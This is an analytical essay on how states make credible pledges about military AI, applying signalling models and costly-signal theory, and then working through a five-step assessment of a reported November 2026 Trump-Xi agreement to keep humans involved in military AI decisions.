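The forum determines which audiences must agree to the wording and which only hear it. In the UN talks every party has to consent, so the wording can be no stronger than the most reluctant party will accept. At a REAIM summit, reluctant states can stay out, which allows firmer language. An analyst can also learn something from a state's decision to sign, even when the wording is uninformative. A bilateral statement needs the agreement of only two governments.

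No other state endorsed the nuclear clause in February 2023. After it was dropped from the November text, Depp recommended taking it to the five nuclear powers on the Security Council, where nobody would worry about legitimising nuclear weapons. Eight months after Depp's article, Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower version in Lima. A drafter whose clause fails in a large forum should check whether the objections came from states whose behaviour the clause was meant to change. If they didn't, a smaller forum may be better.

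A drawback of small forums is that allies who were not in the room have to find out what their partner agreed to, and may fear that the published text leaves something out.

### Speaking in public, in private or both

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, which the second section applied to pledges, the truth is one of two possibilities. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, let the truth vary by degree and let the speaker combine public and private messages.

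Their model can be applied to missile warnings. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 represents how much human checking a government requires before anyone acts on an alert. Every value is equally likely, and only the government knows the true one. After hearing from the government, a rival and an ally each choose how strongly to react. The government wants both reactions to match the true number, and its loss grows with the square of the mismatch. A listener's bias is how much more or less strongly it wants to react than the government would like.

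In private, a listener with a bias of 1/4 or more learns nothing, because the listener knows the government would misstate the number to offset that bias. In public, the government behaves as if it were talking to one listener with the average of the two biases.

Suppose the ally reacts to human checks too strongly by 1/2, because it fears a slower defence, and the rival reacts too weakly by 1/2. Neither would learn anything from a private statement, but their average bias is zero, so the government can tell both the exact truth in public. If the rival has no bias and the ally's is still 1/2, the average is 1/4 and a public statement conveys nothing, so the government should speak to the rival in private. In general, public statements suit audiences with opposite biases, and private ones suit audiences whose average bias is large.

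Combining public and private talk can work better than using either alone. In an example added here, the rival has no bias and the ally has a bias of 0.3. The rival learns everything and the ally learns nothing if the government talks to each in private, whereas both learn only whether the number is above or below 0.8 if it talks in public. The government does slightly better by announcing whether the number is above about 0.79 and, only if it is, giving the rival the exact figure in private. Its expected loss is then 0.1726, compared with 0.1733 for purely private talk and 0.1767 for purely public talk.

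If the government always gave the rival the exact figure in private, the public announcement would affect only the ally, so the government would slant it and the ally would stop believing it. Goltsman and Pavlov likewise find that a speaker may gain by revealing less in private than it could. A government following this advice might announce that a person checks every missile warning, and explain the procedure to the rival's officers in a closed meeting. The briefing should not be so complete that the public statement no longer matters to the rival.

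Domestic audiences can also give a state reason to speak quietly. In *The Logic of "Offstage" Signaling* (2017), the political scientists Roseanne McManus and Keren Yarhi-Milo examined several decades of data on how the United States showed support for weaker states. They found that it tended to support democracies in highly visible ways, such as leaders' visits and public statements, and relied more on less visible means, such as military aid, for autocracies. They argue that a president who publicly supports a dictator will face criticism at home for betraying the country's values.

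Foreign governments closely follow less visible signals such as arms deliveries, while most voters don't. McManus and Yarhi-Milo studied support for partners, so applying their findings to restraint is an extrapolation. Still, a president whose supporters dislike any concession to China could cancel a programme in the budget without giving a speech about it, and Chinese analysts would notice. Voters who favour restraint wouldn't know about the cancellation either, so the president would lose their help.

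### Leaks and comparisons

The best-known combination of public and private promises ended the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 President Kennedy said publicly that the United States would not invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. His brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months, provided Moscow kept this secret. Had this promise been public, Turkey and other NATO allies might have concluded that Washington was trading their protection for its own. When Nikita Khrushchev put the arrangement in a letter, Robert Kennedy returned the letter.

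Kennedy's private promise to remove US missiles from Turkey stayed secret for years, but conditions were favourable. Only a few people knew about it, and Moscow had promised not to reveal it. Khrushchev also didn't have to rely on Kennedy's word for long, because he could see whether the missiles had left, and they were gone by April 1963. A rival couldn't check a private promise about how an army will use its software in the same way.

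The more people hear a private reassurance to allies, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose a government gains 1 from calming its allies, but would lose the 3 it gains from the rival's restraint if the rival discovered that it had told those allies to ignore the pledge. The reassurance is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below one in three. If each ally independently has a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 27 per cent with three allies and 34 per cent with four. These numbers are again invented, but a drafter should count the people who would have to know.

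In Goltsman and Pavlov's model, the listeners don't talk to each other. They note that their results can still hold if the listeners do talk, since each might ignore what the other says. But governments are unlikely to ignore a leaked cable, which is harder to dismiss than a remark.

Audiences can find contradictions in the public record without a leak. On the same day that China's diplomats called for a ban in 2018, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania also found that the Chinese military's own dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets, a much broader definition than the one used in Geneva. In September 2026 Chinese officials could likewise compare Bessent's offer with Trump's speech two days later. These contradictions may come from departments that don't consult one another,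 but a suspicious reader will assume that the version addressed to soldiers is the real one.

### Acts that support the words

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's sinking costs and tying hands. It distinguishes the four by when the government incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on keeping its word. A government incurs sunk costs at the start, whatever happens later. When it ties its hands, it incurs a cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Instalment costs come later but are due whatever happens, and reducible costs come at the start but the government can earn them back by keeping its word.

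Quek illustrates sunk and instalment costs with a nuclear base in an ally's territory. He puts the cost of special storage for nuclear weapons at existing airbases in Europe at $384 million, a sunk cost, and estimates that maintaining one such base costs about $260 million a year, an instalment cost.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. All the acts in this table except the submarines are adapted from their examples.

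| Type of cost | An act that a rival could see | Would it alarm allies? | Would it alarm companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A law that fines companies for releasing the largest models without outside tests | Hardly, since development continues | Yes, especially those that can't easily afford the tests |
| Sunk | Cutting up large uncrewed submarines built to carry nuclear weapons, in view of satellites | Yes, if their defence plans relied on them | The shipbuilders and their suppliers |
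| Instalment | Meters on the chips in big data centres, with inspectors to read them every month | A little, if the readings reveal their own use of American computers | Yes, because they would fear for their secrets |
| Reducible | Paying to make models that outsiders can examine and understand | No | Not much, since customers may pay more for such models |

CSET's researchers count public statements and votes in international bodies as ways for a state to tie its own hands. Snyder and Borghard's findings on audience costs suggest that these constraints are weak. A law with fines gives courts and competitors a reason to object when a company ignores it, although Congress can repeal the law.

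Their examples of sunk costs include large investments in AI testing facilities. A government racing to build AI weapons would want those too, because better testing produces better weapons, so the investments are weaker evidence of restraint than the submarines.

Instalments have the opposite weakness, since a government can stop paying them. Quek notes that such a signal may need support from tied hands. For the meters, that could mean a contract the government can't cancel without notifying the rival, who would then at least know when the readings were going to end.

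Reducible costs are attractive because a sincere government gets most of its money back. The government in the earlier example values its rival's restraint at 3 if it is restrained itself and at 2 if it is racing. Having to spend 2.5 irrecoverably would deter the racing government but leave the restrained one with a gain of only 0.5. If both instead had to place a deposit of 2.5 with a neutral state, to be returned when inspectors confirmed compliance, the racing government would still lose and the restrained one would keep almost all of its 3. The weaker the inspection, the larger the deposit must be. If inspectors would catch only half of all breaches, it would have to exceed 4 to deter cheating.

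Quek tested the four types in controlled experiments. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. Foreign ministries may not respond as people in an experiment do, but the result suggests that a modest gesture of the first three kinds may add no credibility. The models in the table may not be a good exception, though, because a racing government would also want to understand its models and could recover the money just as easily.

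CSET researchers also warn that signals can be "inadvertently costly". When American officials promote "democratic AI" to show commitment to certain values, they also risk a breach with partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

The nuclear clause of February 2023 also seems to have harmed Washington by accident. Washington wanted to show restraint and seems not to have expected its friends to read the clause as an endorsement of nuclear weapons. Unintended harm of this kind does little for credibility, because a racing government could have made the same mistake. A rival may also think it was deliberate and wonder what the government was trying to achieve. The brief recommends including such signals in exercises and focused discussions with allies and competitors, which is an easy way to find out who will be offended before the text is public.

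### Common drafting failures

Most failures are visible before publication to somebody who knows where to look.

1. Nobody could break the promise. Ask three officials separately for an example of a breach. If they can't think of one, or give three incompatible answers, the clause needs a narrower subject or a list.
2. The definition covers only weapons that nobody wants. The armed forces approve the draft quickly and ask for no exemptions, and no programme has to change.
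3. A limit on use sounds like a ban on the weapon. Test readers describe the pledge as a ban, while next year's budget still pays for development. The rival will have read the budget.
4. Officials have moved a clause from one forum to another without asking who else will now read it. The first sign is an objection from a state whose behaviour the clause was never meant to affect, or a launch at which nobody else signs.
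5. Every department has added a qualifier. The text gets longer with each draft while the list of things it forbids gets shorter. Comparing the first draft with the latest is usually enough to reveal this.
6. The two governments have published different words for the same thing, as when Washington wrote "SI incidents" and Beijing wrote "AI". Translators notice such differences first, and drafters often consult them last.
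7. A private assurance contradicts the public text. An ally that was complaining on Monday is content on Tuesday, although nothing has been announced that would explain it.
8. The supporting act was going to happen anyway. It appears in a budget or a company's plans from before the pledge, and a rival's analysts will find the earlier date.
9. The companies hear about the pledge from the news. Within a day a chief executive has described it as meaningless or as a disaster. CSET's researchers expect compatible messages from officials and company leaders to make a commitment more credible, so a drafter should know what the main companies will say before the president speaks.

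## Judging a declaration already made: the Trump-Xi statement on military AI

On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, talking for about an hour in Shenzhen during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This sounded like a much wider commitment than their governments' 2024 statement, which had promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons, but it reached the public as a few sentences in a television interview.

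An analyst in Tokyo advising ministers on how much weight to give the Trump-Xi statement would first have to work out whether Xi agreed to anything. An analyst in Beijing could follow the same five steps more easily, because Chinese officials know what Xi said in the room and only have to judge whether the Americans mean it.

### Step 1: Compare the texts

Lawder and Chiacu quote Bessent describing the agreement in three ways during the interview, and each version forbids something different. He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

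| Would this break the agreement? | Humans in any military decision | No autonomy in major actions | No major operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software starts air strikes on another country without an order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An officer orders a large attack, and the drones choose their own targets | Yes | Probably | No |
| A ship's defences shoot down a missile without asking anyone | Yes, unless switching them on counts as involvement | Probably not | No |
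| An officer glances at each target the software suggests and approves it | No | No | No |
| Software reports a missile attack that isn't happening, and a president orders retaliation | No | No | No |

Until a government writes the rule down, the analyst should assume the narrowest version, which only requires a person to launch a major operation. That version leaves out most of what worries soldiers about drones. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the 2024 statement used, because someone who only watches a screen is involved. Bessent introduced the narrowest version with the words "when it says that both sides agree". He may have had a document in mind, or that may just be how he talks. An ally can ask the American embassy whether he meant a document.

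Trump's own account was vaguer. He told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi were both very interested in super intelligence and thought at least minimum guardrails would be good, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant.

Official American documents add little. The White House publicised a Fox News interview with Trump in *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026). It had published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), within two days of the September summit, but an equivalent for Shenzhen was hard to find in early December.

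The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), appeared on the evening of the meeting, before Bessent spoke. It has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that it "always remains under human control". The sentence doesn't mention armed forces, and it records Xi's view of what both countries should do rather than an agreement. The readout uses "agreed" only once, for a plan to work out how to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

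China's readouts often leave things out, so the omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong. After the Beijing summit in May, the American fact sheet mentioned rare earths, the metals that many electronics depend on, but China's main readout did not (the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*). The Chinese foreign ministry, asked at the time about business deals that Trump had described, neither confirmed nor denied them (The New Arab's *Trump says made 'fantastic trade deals' with Xi*).

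American accounts of what Xi has accepted also have a mixed record. CBS News reported that in September the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese readout in November still used "artificial intelligence". Bessent's record is better, since the incident channel he proposed in September appeared in both governments' texts within a week.

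Suppose an analyst is 60 per cent sure, before reading the Chinese readout, that Xi accepted a rule about military operations. Suppose also that Chinese officials would leave the rule out of the readout half the time if he had accepted it, and always if he hadn't. On finding that the readout omits the rule, the analyst should be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 43 per cent, sure that he accepted it. If officials would omit an accepted rule 80 per cent of the time, the answer is about 55 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but any reasonable ones would leave the question open.

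### Step 2: Ask who each text addresses

CNBC's viewers are mostly investors and business people. Bessent presented the agreement as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, which had few others. Officials had already said they would not announce any tariff agreements, and Bessent gave no specifics about the trade discussion. Trump's party had also just suffered losses in the midterm elections, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) connects those losses to his interest in a farm deal. An administration in that position has a reason to make a short exchange about AI sound like an agreement.

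Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That could reassure investors in American AI companies and anyone who feared that Trump had given something away. Chinese officials who heard the interview could conclude that the United States planned to race as hard as before.

Xinhua's readout has several audiences. The Chinese public reads that Xi is steering "the giant ship" of relations with the United States. Governments at the APEC summit read that their host wants to cooperate on AI safety, which also suits the AI organisation that China launched in July. The version quoted here is in English, for foreigners. An analyst should also check the Chinese version and the military newspapers, which Chinese officers are more likely to read.

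The readout moves directly from AI to Taiwan. Xi told the American side to "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to the relationship, and Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". The tone was softer than in May, when, according to the Chinese readout, Xi warned of "clashes and even conflicts". Analysts at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thought the May warning was meant to delay or stop a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan.

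According to OPB's *Trump in China*, American officials said in May that China wanted the United States to go further and say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence. The November readout attributes only the old formula to Trump. Its writers evidently didn't invent the concession they wanted most, which is a reason to trust what they did include.

The Taiwan lines may also help explain why the readout has no military rule. The Chinese government regards Taiwan as an internal matter and might not want to promise Washington publicly how it would conduct an operation there. This is a guess, but a Taiwanese analyst should take it seriously. China describes its coastguard patrols around Taiwan as law enforcement, so even a published rule about "military operations" might not cover a blockade by coastguard ships.

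### Step 3: List what happened around it

Governments do so many things in a week that a list of surrounding events can make any promise look insincere. For each event, the analyst should ask whether a government that intended to keep the promise would have acted differently.

On the day of the meeting, Trump told APEC leaders that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). In the same speech he said that "we have to be careful" with the technology. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the speech with Xi's call for human control. But Trump was talking about rules for the whole industry, and he could reject those and still insist that a person launch American air strikes. The speech therefore gives little indication of whether he would keep the promise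 that Bessent described.

Washington had announced its latest chip controls three days before the meeting. Bessent defended them on CNBC, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. Neither the controls nor the remark would break a rule about launching military operations, but they may explain the Chinese omission. Officials whose country had just lost access to chips may not have wanted to help Bessent advertise a success. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the controls to test the truce between the two countries.

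The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. Human officers could still launch every operation it plans, so the name alone doesn't prove that the Americans don't mean what they say, though a Chinese analyst could cite it as proof. The command will need rules on who can order what, and those rules are a good place to look for signs that the agreement changed anything.

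Trump's earlier remarks are a reason to be cautious about the word "guardrails". He welcomed the idea in May. In September he expected no moves towards them, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By November he wanted a minimum. The November remark might look like steady progress to someone who had heard only the May one, or like a change of heart to someone who had heard only the September one.

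The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin that day. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reported that the three spent more than an hour on subjects that included nuclear arms and Ukraine, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported agreements on energy and nuclear risks. Their willingness to talk about avoiding nuclear war makes it more plausible that Trump and Xi would also agree that software should not start a nuclear war.

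The leaders' own meeting lasted only an hour, probably with interpreters. Between them, Xinhua and Ng mention trade, farm goods, drugs, migrants, telephone fraud, Taiwan, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, as well as AI. If the leaders divided the hour evenly, AI got less than seven minutes, including any translation. That is enough time to agree on a principle, but hardly enough to settle which operations are "major".

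### Step 4: Ask whether a government that planned to ignore it would have said the same

An insincere American government could almost certainly have made the same statement, because doing so would not have angered its other audiences. The test from the second section is what a racing government would lose with those audiences by making the statement. Bessent had already told them that the agreement wouldn't affect the competition. No company has to slow down, and no ally loses a weapon it relies on. American officers already work under a directive that requires human judgment over the use of force, and they could keep to the narrowest version of the statement without changing any procedures.

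A Chinese government that planned to automate its forces could just as easily have called for AI to stay "under human control". Xi had used nearly the same words at the White House in September, so repeating them in Shenzhen gave nobody new information.

The statement could still be true. Few generals would want software to start a war without asking anyone, and political leaders want that even less. Kania found that the Chinese army's commanders distrust even human subordinates who act on their own. Both governments are therefore likely to do what the narrowest version of the promise requires, whether or not they made it, and each would benefit if the other knew this. If American commanders believe that a person has to order any Chinese attack, they have less reason to treat a malfunctioning drone as the start of one.

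The analyst should therefore separate two questions that ministers tend to treat as one: whether a human will launch any major American or Chinese operation in the next few years, and whether either government will limit the drones, targeting software or missile defences it is building. The answer to the first is almost certainly yes, and the analyst could have said so before Shenzhen. The statement gives almost no evidence either way on the second.

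If China gives up so little by making the promise, it is odd that its government didn't publish it. The chip controls, the Taiwan question or the usual practice in Chinese readouts could explain the omission. Or Xi may have made only his usual remark about human control, and Bessent turned it into a military rule. Another possibility, which would matter more to military planners, is that the Chinese armed forces objected to publication because they have plans that a broader version of the rule would restrict. The analyst in Tokyo can't tell from public texts which explanation is right, and should say so in the briefing.

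### Step 5: Look for reactions, and record silence carefully

By early December it was hard to find any comment from the Chinese foreign ministry on Bessent's account. Its silence is weak evidence against him, since the ministry also let Trump's claims pass in May. However, Chinese ministries can confirm things quickly when they want to. Ng reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the commerce ministry announced that the two countries' new trade board had held its first session six days earlier. A similar notice about military AI from the defence ministry would be much stronger evidence than another statement from Bessent, because the ministry's officers would have to carry out the rule.

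Allies are harder to read. Trump called Sanae Takaichi to brief her after the Shenzhen talks, so a Japanese analyst should start with the notes of that call. If he described a military rule to her, that would be better evidence than the interview, since he would expect her officials to ask questions about it. Not mentioning one would also be informative. A South Korean or Estonian analyst whose government had no such call can ask Washington whether the rule covers systems that defend allied territory.

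Lawder and Chiacu quote no ally, legislator or AI company on the agreement, but one news story can't show that all of them kept quiet. Legislators may have commented in hearings or newsletters, and companies may have spoken to officials in private. Until somebody has checked, the briefing should say "not known" instead of "no reaction", because ministers may take "no reaction" to mean consent.

Even a confirmed silence would have several explanations. A company might say nothing because it had no objection to the narrowest version, or because it had never heard of it. American technology executives also had another subject to discuss that week, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang had resigned after a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Silence from campaigners against autonomous weapons would be more surprising, because they usually criticise weak wording within days.

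*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the newest report on the agreement's contents, dated 28 November, notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. An analyst should date the briefing and check for newer reports before ministers use it.

### Three readings of the same words

The statement may have been empty. On this reading, Bessent needed an achievement, and he described a general remark by Xi about human control as a military rule. The shortage of trade results and the missing sentence in the readout fit this account. But Bessent had said before the summit that the November talks would cover human authority over consequential decisions, so the subject was already on the American agenda and he probably didn't invent it afterward.

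Another reading is that the two leaders told each other that neither wants software to start a war, which takes only a few minutes of conversation. This would explain why the wording was loose, why the Americans didn't publish a text and why the Chinese didn't contradict Bessent. If so, the agreement would be worth having but would restrict very little.

The most hopeful reading is that Shenzhen was a first step towards a written text. Bessent's earlier remarks give this some support. In May he told CNBC that the two sides had discussed setting up guardrails for AI, and by late September the governments had agreed on an incident channel and a regular dialogue. So his television interviews have sometimes preceded official documents by a few months. But neither government had published details of the channel by mid-November, and a text about military operations could be just as vague.

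The modest reading fits the evidence best so far. These events would change that judgement:

| What the analyst might see | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both governments publish the same sentence about military operations | Xi did agree, and a fuller text is more likely |
| Washington repeats the rule, and Beijing again writes only "under human control" | Bessent probably overstated what Xi had accepted |
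| Either government defines "major" or lists the actions covered | Officials are turning the principle into a text |
| New American or Chinese doctrine names the officer who must approve an operation | The rule affects soldiers, whatever the diplomats publish |
| Defence officials join the AI dialogue, which has so far been part of the trade talks | Both governments see the rule as military business |
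| Nobody mentions the agreement again | It was probably empty, or too obvious to need repeating |

A change in doctrine would be the most convincing of these but also the slowest. It could take years, and much Chinese doctrine is secret. An analyst should also check when officers began work on any new rule. If the Pentagon was already revising its directive before Shenzhen, the revision is not evidence that the agreement had any effect.

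The first real opportunity for evidence is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. The analyst should focus on the two governments' own readouts of that meeting. The lack of an AI clause in a joint G20 statement would mean little, because the statement would need the consent of many other governments and Trump has just promised to block global rules. Tariffs may also take up most of the leaders' time, because their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

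The analyst can decide in advance how much the Miami readouts should change the estimate. Suppose the starting chances are 30 per cent for the empty reading, 50 for the modest one and 20 for the first step. Suppose also that the two readouts have a 5 per cent chance of containing a matching sentence on military AI if the statement was empty, 20 per cent if it was modest and 60 per cent if it was a first step. If the sentence appears, the first step becomes the most likely reading, at about 51 per cent, and the empty one falls to 6. If it doesn't appear, the first step falls to about 10 per cent, the empty reading rises to 37 and the modest one is at 52.

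So a matching sentence in Miami should change the analyst's mind much more than its absence would. Writing these numbers down before the summit also makes it harder to claim afterwards that the outcome was obvious. If the Miami readouts don't mention military AI, the next things to check are whether defence officials have joined the AI dialogue and what rules the Pentagon writes for its new command.
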